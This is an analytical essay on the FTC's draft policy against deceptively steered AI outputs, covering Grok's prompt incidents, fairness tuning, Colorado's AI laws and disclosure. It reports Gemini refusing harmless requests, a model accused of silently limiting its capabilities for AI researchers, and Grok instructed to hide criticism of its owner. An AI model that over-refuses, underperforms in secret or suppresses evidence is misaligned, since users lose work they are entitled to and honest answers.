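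Suppose a chatbot mentions a certain criticism of its owner in 80 of 100 answers, but in only 32 of 100 after a line is added to its system prompt. The line cuts mentions by 60 percent. Users could easily mistake this for random variation, because about a third of them would still see the criticism, but comparing the two sets of answers reveals a consistent effect.

A specific line in a system prompt, like a specific grading instruction, is better evidence of its author's purpose than a vague one. It is hard to see why anyone would tell a chatbot to omit criticism of a named person unless they wanted that result. But an instruction to "use reputable sources" could be an honest attempt at accuracy, or it could reflect the company's slanted idea of which sources are reputable.

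### Why the words don't settle the effect

Models follow instructions unevenly. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. Some researchers reported that prompts reduced unsafe or biased answers. Others found that models lost track of instructions in long conversations, obeyed some rules more than others, or followed a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one. The order of the instructions could also matter. The review concludes that a reader cannot reliably infer the intent behind a prompt, or the model's behaviour, from the text alone.

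The review collects researchers' claims, so it gives no overall rate at which models obey. Its papers date from 2022 to 2025, and current models may well do better. But Neumann and colleagues argue that better models would not solve the whole problem, partly because several parties write instructions for the same system. The developer sets basic rules, the deploying business adds its own, and the user's requests usually have the lowest priority. In one of their examples, a system-level rule bars content about real public figures, and a user asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the developer wrote that rule, someone who read only the deploying business's prompt could not explain the refusal.

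Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a rule but the model's answers do not. The FTC could make the opposite mistake and treat an objectionable instruction as proof of slanted answers. If a company tells its chatbot to hide evidence and the chatbot does not do so, the company has still broken a promise to aim at the best answer. But no user has received "a worse output", which is the FTC's stated objection. The FTC would have a much stronger case if it could show that the instruction changed the answers.

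### Grok and its owner's critics

Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users noticed that its system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking anyone, thinking it "would help", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

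The instruction did not fully work. While it was active, a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Grok replied that it lacked the data to answer definitively but that Musk was a "notable contender", and it also revealed the instruction. After the instruction was removed, Euronews (2025) found that Grok simply answered "Elon Musk". Around that time, Nolan also questioned Grok about Musk and got a more qualified answer, that he amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog". A few answers to differently worded questions cannot show how much the instruction changed Grok's answers.

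The purpose of the change is clearer than its effect. Babuschkin did not explain how the employee thought the change would help. The employee may have considered the sources unreliable or wanted to spare the company embarrassment. But an order to ignore all sources that make a certain accusation excludes good evidence along with bad, and this one protected two named people. This was deliberate steering by the person who wrote it. That conclusion does not depend on whether Musk or Trump spreads misinformation.

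Even Sayyed's narrower proposal, which is limited to verifiable claims, might cover the February instruction. If a company told users that its chatbot searched all the relevant posts and articles, an instruction to skip some of them would make that claim false.

### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered, then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

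xAI reversed the change and said that whoever made it had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks on employees' changes. SpaceDaily adds that the company also promised to publish its prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

Going by xAI's own description, this too was deliberate steering, since someone wanted Grok to give a particular political response. The irrelevant replies, such as those that brought up the subject in conversations about baseball, were probably accidental, and they revealed the change. If Grok had raised the subject only when users asked about South Africa, the steering could have lasted much longer.

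Grok wrote in a reply to a user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its prompt deserves somewhat more weight than its account of its training, because the prompt is part of the text it is processing. In February, Grok's description of its instructions turned out to be right. But a prompt does not normally include who wrote it or whether the company approved it, so the prompt could not have shown whether xAI's management had ordered the change.

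### The antisemitic posts

The July incident is harder to classify. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public prompt. According to PolitiFact, the new prompt included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

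xAI blamed a different set of instructions. In the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which remained live for 16 hours. It ran removal tests and identified three passages as the main causes. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Together, xAI said, these led Grok to set aside its "core values" to make replies engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

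xAI suspended Grok's replies, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. If its account is correct, the antisemitism was an unintended skew. Nothing in the three passages asks for praise of Hitler, and two of them would look unremarkable in the prompt of a customer-service bot. Someone reading them beforehand would probably not have predicted the result. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and kept Grok running for several more hours while it investigated, but that seems too short a time to say that the company had accepted them as a side effect.

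There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people was not in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders could not have checked it. And on 12 July, about a day after xAI's statement, Musk gave another explanation. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as writing that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be partly right, because a prompt can bring out tendencies that a model learned in training. An investigator could test this by giving the same three passages to another company's model.

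The public prompt change makes classification harder still. xAI evidently wanted Grok to be more willing to make politically incorrect claims, so that willingness was deliberate steering, though the company had disclosed the instruction. If the new public prompt also contributed to the antisemitic posts, they were an unintended result of deliberate steering. Such a result doesn't clearly fit either of the FTC's two categories, hallucination and design. Testing might have prevented it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users view system prompts, recommends checking that each prompt change has the intended effect, but xAI ran its removal tests only after the posts had appeared.

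A possible parallel arose in June 2026, when, according to a *Fortune* headline, Anthropic faced an accusation of "secret sabotage" because its model Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. A company could impose such a limit through a system prompt, training or separate filtering software. Users would find it hard to tell which, and the method would make no difference under the FTC's theory.

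### When an employee acts alone

xAI blamed a single employee in February and an unauthorized change in May. An employer is generally responsible for what its staff do in the course of their work, even if they break its rules, and the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. So "an employee did it" would be a weak defence if the agency relied on a claim about Grok's behaviour. Had xAI guaranteed that Grok considered every relevant source, the February instruction would have made that false, whoever wrote it.

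The defence is stronger against a claim about aims. xAI could argue that a company's aims are the ones it has approved, and that an employee who evades review is acting against them. On that view, "truth-seeking" remained an honest description of what xAI was trying to build. The FTC might reply that users receive the system as it runs, and that while the instruction was in force, the system's purpose included protecting Musk and Trump. The draft does not resolve this disagreement.

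The company's response would be useful evidence, because once managers know about an instruction and keep it, its purpose becomes the company's own. xAI removed the February line quickly, and The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying it was "obviously not in line with our values". This supports the company's account, although a company that had approved the line might have responded the same way once caught.

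Investigators would therefore want the change records, which should show who wrote the line, who approved it and who could have stopped it. xAI has published little of this. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to those responsible for the May change. The defence is also weaker when repeated. xAI learned in February that one employee could change Grok's prompt without anyone's approval, so by May it could hardly call another such change unforeseeable, even if it had not wanted the result.

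If blaming an employee were a complete defence, companies would have a reason to keep their approval procedures loose. It would be more sensible for the FTC to excuse an unauthorized change only if the company had reasonable controls and corrected the problem promptly.

### When a customer writes the prompt

Many businesses offer chatbots that combine another company's model with their own system prompt. The FTC addresses its draft to companies that "market" AI systems, which would include these businesses. BCLP thinks the implications extend to virtually any company whose AI tool generates output for end users.

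Suppose a seller of dietary supplements advertises an "impartial health adviser" built on another developer's model. In the system prompt, the seller instructs the model to recommend the seller's products and leave out studies that found no benefit. The seller made the promise and wrote the instruction that broke it, so the seller's purpose should count. The developer supplied a general tool and may never have seen the prompt. In the Rytr case, the FTC issued an order against a developer for giving others the means to deceive, but it has since set that order aside.

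Responsibility is less clear when the slant comes from the developer. A newspaper might honestly promise readers a neutral election assistant and write a neutral prompt, without knowing that the developer's instructions favour one party. Neumann and colleagues observe that the parties writing instructions for the same system often cannot see each other's. The newspaper would have kept any promise about its own aims but broken any promise that the answers would be neutral. The FTC would be better able to show purpose in a case against the developer, provided that the developer had made its own claims to the public.

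### Ordinary prompts

The FTC contrasts "unexpected objectives" with those that users set or can reasonably expect, in a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). Most commercial system prompts move answers away from something a user might want. Whether such a prompt is deceptive depends mainly on whether users would expect its objective.

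A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only the bank's own products. A customer who wants the best savings account would then hear about one that pays 3 percent, even if a rival pays 4.5 percent, which is $150 more a year on $10,000. The answer does not fully serve the customer, but a reasonable person expects a bank's assistant to promote the bank. They would not expect the bank to have it say, falsely, that no rival pays more. They also would not expect it to promote the bank if the bank had advertised it as an independent guide to savings.

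A tutoring chatbot's prompt might forbid it to give answers, so a student who asks for the answer to a homework question would get a hint instead. The hint is a worse output if judged by what the student wants at that moment. But a reasonable user expects a tutor to teach, and the school or parent who chose the product probably wants it to withhold answers. ACT asks the FTC to distinguish this kind of legitimate product design from deception. The chatbot should still say that it is withholding the answer. If the prompt told it to pretend not to know, it would mislead the student about what the product can do.

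The third prompt tells a chatbot to avoid politics. Hardly anyone would object to this in an airline's chatbot. People do ask general-purpose chatbots about politics, so they may not expect the restriction there. But as with safety training, if the chatbot refuses openly, they at least know to look elsewhere.

The instruction also doesn't define politics, so the model has to classify each question. It might refuse to discuss whether a higher minimum wage helps workers, because that sounds political, but explain what the increase costs restaurants, because that sounds like economics. The company's neutral rule would then have produced an unintended skew. The company could find the skew by testing matched pairs of questions, and if it then left the prompt unchanged, the skew would become a known side effect. If the company had instead given the model a list of forbidden subjects that all embarrassed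 the same party, an investigator would have good reason to suspect deliberate steering.

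## Could fairness tuning count as distortion?

Fairness tuning means changing a model to reduce differences in how it treats or represents groups of people. The FTC uses it as an example of wrongful steering. In a passage the Cato Institute quotes, the agency writes that companies might "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'". It is especially concerned about companies that do this under pressure from state anti-discrimination laws.

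### The argument from disparate impact

A practice has a disparate impact when it harms a protected group, such as one race or sex, more than others, whatever the motive. A warehouse that requires its staff to lift 40 kilograms will reject more women than men, even if nobody there wants to exclude women. Some laws hold the employer liable unless it can show that the requirement is necessary for the job.

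The FTC thinks this kind of liability leads developers to falsify results. As the ACLU notes, the FTC's draft repeats a claim from President Trump's December 2025 order that Colorado's law may "force AI models to produce false results". Suppose a model accurately predicts who will repay a loan, and its predictions differ between two groups. The developer fears a lawsuit over the difference, so it adjusts the predictions until both groups have the same approval rate. Some of the predictions are now wrong, and a lender that bought the model for its accuracy doesn't know why.

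A month later the FTC set out its objections to disparate-impact liability at length in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, and announced that it would stop bringing such claims. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) dates the statement to 7 August and describes related moves by the Justice Department and the federal housing and consumer-finance agencies. The FTC argues that almost any policy affects some groups differently, so a company can reliably protect itself only by balancing its outcomes by race, sex and so on. It acknowledges that companies can defend a practice as a business necessity, but cites a commentator who says many employers act as though that defence gives them no real protection. Legal commentary is thin evidence for a claim about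 how companies behave.

In its August statement, the FTC quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's view that a racial imbalance can result from "any number of innocent private decisions", and that nobody should presume the institution guilty. By the same reasoning, a political lean in a chatbot's answers does not show that its developer wanted one. The FTC is confident that courts can uncover a hidden purpose by other means. It cites *Arlington Heights* (1977), in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as the sequence of events before a decision and departures from the usual procedure. An AI company's change records and approval rules could supply the same kind of evidence.

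### Two hiring models

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In the first group 50 are qualified, and in the second 30 are. The model selects exactly those 80 people. The employer is worried about the gap between the groups and has the developer force the model to select 40 from each. It now rejects 10 qualified people from the first group and accepts 10 unqualified people from the second. That makes 20 errors in 200, so accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent.

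This is the situation the FTC has in mind. The developer set out to equalize the numbers and knowingly accepted the errors as a side effect. If it went on selling the model to other employers as the most accurate it could build, without mentioning the adjustment, the FTC would have a good argument that the developer had deceived them.

Now suppose that 50 people in each group are qualified, but the records used to train the model mark only 30 in the second group as qualified, because past managers overlooked the other 20. A model that matches the records perfectly is right about only 90 percent of the applicants. If the developer finds the 20 people and corrects the model, it will be right about everyone, but its score against the records will fall to 90 percent.

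| | Selected from each group | Right about the applicants | Matches the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, no adjustment | 50 and 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Accurate records, equal numbers forced | 40 and 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty records, no adjustment | 50 and 30 | 90% | 100% |
| Faulty records, perfect correction | 50 and 50 | 100% | 90% |

Before any adjustment, the two models select the same numbers of applicants and match their records equally well. A regulator that treated the records as the truth would accuse the second developer of suppressing accuracy when the developer had improved it. Telling the cases apart requires independent evidence of who was qualified. Later job performance would help, but employers see it only for the people they hired, and the 20 overlooked applicants were not hired.

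Even a developer that knows the records are wrong can make the model less accurate. Suppose it knows that past managers overlooked 20 qualified people in the second group, but not which ones, so it selects 20 at random from the 70 the model had rejected. On average, about 6 of them would be qualified and 14 would not. The model would then judge about 86 percent of the applicants correctly, down from 90 percent. Both groups would have 50 people selected, as they would after the perfect correction.

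The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, tells the FTC that testing and debiasing "makes systems more accurate, not less". Testing can reveal errors, but whether debiasing removes them depends on what is wrong with the model and how the developer changes it.

The FTC's argument has a similar weakness, because disparate-impact law does not demand equal numbers. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rough test that US employment agencies have used, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The perfect model in the first example fails this test because it selects 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. The employer could pass by selecting 40 people from the second group and keeping all 50 from the first, making 10 errors for an accuracy of 95 percent. It could also defend the gap on the grounds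 that the model selects exactly the people who can do the job, and if it trusted that defence, it could leave the model unchanged and lose no accuracy.

### What Colorado's laws require

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, referred to unequal effects. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on the basis of age, race, sex or another protected characteristic. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. The word "unlawful" arguably allowed gaps that a company could justify, but a cautious developer might still have equalized its results.

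That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, six weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the requirements for a risk management programme and impact assessments, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Developers must give the businesses that use these systems a description of their intended uses, training data and known limitations, along with instructions for human review. The businesses must tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including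 the system's role. The person can then have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

None of these provisions requires a developer to change a model's output. The right to correct data excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If a lender has recorded an applicant's income as $30,000 when it is $50,000, the applicant can have the figure corrected, and the new score should be more accurate. But the applicant can't demand a better score from the same figures. A human reviewer may overrule the system, which changes the decision without changing the model's prediction.

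The law excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them, such as a general-purpose chatbot, provided that nobody markets or configures it for the covered decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output for those decisions. The law therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot that meets these conditions when it answers questions about history or the minimum wage, even though answers of this sort are the FTC's main concern.

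The agency's best support in the text is a section on liability, which confirms that both developers and the businesses using their systems can be liable under state anti-discrimination laws for decisions those systems influenced. Courts must divide the fault between them, and a company cannot use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to someone else. This liability might well make developers worry about unequal results.

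But the liability comes from existing discrimination laws, and the new section limits a developer's share to uses that the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Developers can face such claims outside Colorado too. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a disparate-impact claim proceed against a maker of hiring software. The plaintiff had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and all had rejected him.

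The FTC concedes in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", PPC Land reports. The FTC's press release goes further, saying the law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" (FTC). That would be a debatable reading of the 2024 law and is a poor one of the new law. The Cato Institute makes a similar mistake when it attributes a "disparate impact" standard to SB 26-189 and says that bills like it would force companies to train their models in a particular way, add caveats or withhold outputs. The text contains neither that standard nor those requirements.

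### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law on constitutional grounds. According to Cato, the company argues that it has trained its model to seek "objective truth" and state the facts plainly, whatever their political implications. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law compelled developers to discriminate, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution.

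The Justice Department's argument does not depend on deception, whereas the FTC's complaint is that customers don't know what companies are doing. If a state forced companies to favour applicants by race, the department would presumably object even if every company told its customers exactly what it was doing.

On 27 April the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law until the state had finished making its rules and the court had ruled on the constitutional challenge. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes this as a temporary restraining order. According to PPC Land, the order also covered any legislation amending the 2024 law, so it might delay enforcement of the replacement. As of early July, PPC Land reported no decision on the constitutional claims. The court may never decide them, since courts often dismiss challenges to repealed laws.

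The ACLU argues that laws like Colorado's don't restrict truthful speech, because discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct, which governments may regulate. It relies on *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), where the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex. This is a good answer to a free-speech objection, at least for tools that make decisions about people, but it doesn't address the FTC's point about accuracy. A law that regulates only conduct could still lead a developer to make a hiring model less accurate, as in the first example above.

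The ACLU also argues that models often give inaccurate results when nobody corrects them for bias. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended more men than women for jobs because men looked for them more aggressively, regardless of qualifications. The algorithm was learning from job-hunting habits, much as the second hiring model learned from faulty records.

### Face recognition

ZwillGen offers face recognition as the definitive example of fairness and accuracy improving together. Developers trained early systems mostly on white men's faces, and the systems worked less well on everyone else.

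Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, a simpler task than identifying the person. IBM's program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8 percent of the darker-skinned women.

The companies then released new versions, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 percent at IBM and 1.5 percent at Microsoft. Overall error rates had fallen too, so the companies had not simply shifted errors from one group to another. Microsoft said it had broadened its training data, but it had also improved the program itself, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

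It is hard to see how the FTC could object to this. Each photograph has a right answer, and the developer made the program give that answer more often. The company pursued fairness and accuracy with the same change, so a document showing that it wanted a fairer product would not be evidence of distortion.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites a 2024 National Academies report as finding that some face recognition technology is still less accurate for certain groups, including Black and Asian people and women. ZwillGen therefore overstates the technology's progress when it says that face recognition now works equally well for all demographic groups.

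In 2023 the FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using face recognition in its stores without testing or monitoring the accuracy of the matches. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) relies on this case to argue that biased systems are themselves likely to be unfair under Section 5. A week after EPIC filed, the FTC announced that Section 5 does not ban discrimination. The agency could still bring a case like Rite Aid's over false matches, but not on the ground that they affected some groups more than others.

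### Language models

The evidence on language models is more mixed. Nicholas Meade, Elinor Poole-Dayan and Siva Reddy (2022) compared several methods of reducing stereotypes in older models. They found that models that scored better on stereotyping tests often became worse at predicting text. Text prediction measures accuracy only in the technical sense of matching the training text.

A more direct conflict arises when groups differ in fact. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues compiled 16,000 questions, many of which a model can answer correctly only if it distinguishes between groups. For example, US law on compulsory military service applies to men and not to women. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make models treat groups alike when they shouldn't. If fairness tuning led a chatbot to tell a woman that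 she had to register for the draft, the tuning would have caused a factual error.

Stereotypes also cause errors. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave models short passages about people from different groups and asked questions about them. When the passage contained the answer, the models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer fitted a stereotype than if it contradicted one. A developer could reduce both bias and error by getting the models to rely more on the passage. Training them to reply "unknown" whenever a question mentioned race would also close the gap, but they would then fail to answer those questions even when the passage contained the answer.

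These experiments used models that are now out of date, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The difference between the two remedies still matters to a regulator. ZwillGen says that a model is malfunctioning if it advises women differently from men who ask the same question. This is usually right for questions about salaries or tax, but some medical advice should depend on the patient's sex. A matched-pair test would detect the difference in both cases, but the tester would need to know the subject matter to judge whether it was a fault.

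### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms and of non-white American founding fathers. Some also complained that Gemini refused to draw white people when asked. On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

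Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. He wrote that users around the world who ask for a picture of someone walking a dog may not want to see people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

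Google had a reason to adjust the images. Image generators learn from published pictures, which can exaggerate existing differences. The Lawyers' Committee cites a 2023 Bloomberg study that found another generator showed some groups less often than they appear in the workforce. Suppose 40 percent of a country's doctors are women, but only 10 percent of a generator's pictures of doctors show women. Raising that share to 40 percent would make the set of pictures more accurate, but raising it further to 70 percent would make the set less accurate again, even though each picture could still show a plausible doctor.

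A picture of a German soldier in 1943 is different because the user has asked for a particular time and place. According to Google, it deliberately steered the outputs toward variety, which unintentionally caused the historical errors. The excessive refusals were also unintended. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 may likewise have been an unintended result of deliberate steering.

Google's explanation is plausible, since it is hard to see what the company would gain from pictures of multiracial Nazis, but it is the company's own account. If testers had seen such pictures before the launch and managers had released the feature anyway, the errors would have been a known side effect.

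The FTC could argue that the distinction hardly matters because Google chose the underlying adjustment and users had not asked for it. Google could reply that people who request a picture of "a doctor" leave the details to the generator and don't expect any particular result. That reply works for the doctor but not for the soldier, because the user's request ruled out what Google's tuning added. The agency would therefore have a stronger case about the historical pictures, even though Google didn't intend them, than about the variety it did intend.

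### What would users expect?

EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. If so, an adjustment that the law requires cannot serve an unexpected objective. The ACLU makes a related argument from the FTC's draft, which says that consumers would not expect content clearly unprotected by the First Amendment. The ACLU reasons that because the Constitution does not protect discrimination in hiring, consumers would not expect an AI system to discriminate either.

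Both arguments are persuasive about the general aim but deal less with how a developer pursues it. An employer might expect a hiring model to comply with discrimination law and still be surprised to learn that the developer had replaced 10 qualified applicants with 10 unqualified ones. EPIC and the National Consumer Law Center both cite a civil rights coalition's poll in which 75 percent of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll doesn't show whether those respondents would accept less accurate predictions to achieve this.

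Whether an adjustment is deceptive also depends on whose expectations count. Employers usually buy and use hiring models, but applicants are the ones affected. The ACLU points out that the FTC has treated workers as consumers when companies use AI to evaluate them. In the first example, the employer ordered the adjustment, so it wasn't deceived. The 10 qualified applicants who lost their places might feel wronged, but they would have a claim of deception only if someone had led them to believe that the model judged them solely on merit. Discrimination law seems to offer them a more natural remedy.

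The Lawyers' Committee says that the FTC has not documented a single consumer who was deceived because a company tried to comply with civil rights law. It also argues that the FTC's theory leads to absurd results. Under that theory, it says, it would be deceptive to fix a tenant-screening system that approved white applicants and denied similarly situated Black ones. This example is a little unfair to the agency. If the applicants are alike in every way that matters to a landlord, treating them alike makes the system more accurate, and the FTC has no reason to object. The hard cases arise when the groups differ on something relevant, such as income, and people disagree about whether the difference is real, whether it predicts unpaid rent and whether a landlord should use it.

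Cato shares the FTC's concern that state laws may push companies to alter what their models produce, but it doesn't want the FTC to decide which outputs are true. It asks whether a tool that consistently favours a viewpoint backed by strong evidence would count as distorted or accurate. It also asks where the agency would draw the line between a mistake and "willful manipulation", and whether a company could escape liability by calling a result a hallucination. Cato would rather have the FTC teach people how to assess AI outputs.

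Education might help someone reading a chatbot's answer about history, who can check another source. It would do little for a rejected job applicant, who sees only the decision and can't compare it with the records, the other applicants or the model's earlier version. Colorado's new law would at least entitle that applicant to an explanation and a chance to correct the data.

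## Would disclosure make the distinction unnecessary?

The FTC offers companies a way to avoid these disputes. In its summary of the draft, it writes that truthful statements about a model's aims may avert deception, provided they "make clear" that the company is prioritizing objectives consumers did not request and would not expect. Users who had that information would not be surprised by a slant, so it would matter much less whether the slant was deliberate.

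### What counts as adequate notice

The draft doesn't prescribe wording for the notice. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a notice must be prominent and unambiguous enough to change the impression consumers would otherwise have. A line in the terms of service fails because a small correction does not undo a prominent claim. A notice that appears once and then moves to the fine print would probably fail too. The more an objective departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice must be.

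Sayyed thinks this part of the draft follows existing law. One precedent he cites is *Removatron* (1989), in which an appeals court ruled against a company that had advertised its hair-removal machine as permanently effective. Disclaimers help an advertiser only if they leave readers with an accurate impression.

Under this sliding scale, a bank's assistant that promotes the bank's own accounts would need hardly any notice. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker had trained it to leave out research unfavourable to one party would need a notice that users keep seeing, perhaps beside each affected answer.

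Anthropic re-released its model Claude Fable 5 with safety filters that pass questions on certain dangerous subjects to weaker models. The Cato Institute thinks this would appear deceptive under the FTC's theory. Showing users a message whenever the switch happens would remove most of the difficulty, since they would know the answer came from a weaker model.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) discusses Truthly, a chatbot that openly takes a Catholic view and disclaims impartiality, but whose slogan is that it "tells you the truth". Its concern is that the disclaimer would fail because consumers could not reconcile it with the slogan. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice. People who choose a Catholic chatbot expect Catholic answers, and the sliding scale requires least of companies whose objectives are unsurprising.

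Vague notices are a bigger problem. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. An employer would learn almost nothing from that. In the earlier hiring example, where the developer forced equal numbers from two groups, a useful notice would mention the adjustment and the fall in accuracy from 100 to 90 percent. But a general-purpose chatbot balances so many objectives that a notice this specific about each of them would be too long for most people to read.

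### A company can't disclose what it doesn't know

A company can disclose deliberate steering or a known side effect it has accepted, but it can't describe an unintended bias it doesn't know about. It could warn that its chatbot may have undiscovered biases, but this is true of every chatbot and doesn't tell users which way to correct for them. A general warning would also be a poor defence for a company that had already measured a bias, because telling users that a chatbot "may" be biased is misleading if the company knows that it is, and in which direction.

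If an AI's outputs turn out to lean in a way that no notice mentioned, the FTC still has to find out whether the company knew. That is easier than finding out what the company wanted, because a dated test result can show what it knew. For this purpose, the agency could treat deliberate steering and known side effects alike, since the company could have disclosed either.

The three imaginary companies' models all refused 12 percent of requests for speeches against immigration and 5 percent of those for speeches in favour. The first company had never run the test, so it had nothing to report. The second was trying to prevent harassment and the third was following an executive's political order, but both could publish the two percentages. Either notice would help someone choosing a chatbot to write speeches, who might not care why the gap existed.

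But the third company might also falsely claim that the gap came from its rules against harassment. Its figures would still be true, but the FTC would need the same internal evidence as before to prove the explanation false. Disclosure can therefore make the distinction unnecessary for users who care only about how a chatbot behaves, but somebody still has to check what a company says about its aims.

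Even an honest statement of aims can give users the wrong idea about a chatbot's answers. Gab told users it had built Arya on conservative principles, but Arya mostly gave left-leaning arguments in the *Washington Post*'s test.

### What companies could publish

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the FTC's draft but support transparency about AI systems. They prefer factual disclosures to companies' descriptions of their own values. Both kinds of disclosure have gaps.

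| Disclosure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions, word for word | What the model learned in training, and whether it obeys |
| Behaviour rules | What the company says it wants | Whether the model behaves that way |
| Model documentation | How the company built and tested the model | Whatever the company left out |
| Test results | How the model behaved on the questions asked | The cause of any lean, and untested subjects |

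The three groups find system prompts promising because the text already exists. A company can publish its prompt without taking a side in a political argument. But a published prompt may be incomplete, as it was when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line missing from its public record.

Published behaviour rules are easier to read. The ACLU cites OpenAI's rules, under which the company's models should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. Outsiders can test a model against such a rule, although the company has plenty of discretion over which sources count as "reliable".

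Model documentation often takes the form of a model card, which the three groups compare to a nutrition label. Many developers already publish model cards, but there is no standard format, and the groups cite an analysis of about 32,000 cards that found they vary in how informative they are. The groups think current benchmarks are too flawed for the government to require test results. They would instead use tests to support claims that companies choose to make, which is how the substantiation doctrine already works.

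FDD wants a more targeted notice. It asks the FTC to require chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from a hostile government, and compares this to the agency's rule that endorsers disclose hidden connections to a seller. The label would identify an answer's source regardless of the developer's aim, so it could alert users to a slant the developer never intended. The developer would still have to know where the material came from.

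Making these documents available would not be enough to satisfy the FTC. A system prompt on a developer's website is about as easy to overlook as the terms of service. The company would also need to put a short statement in the product, and someone would have to decide which of the prompt's many instructions to mention in it.

### The government's rules for its own purchases

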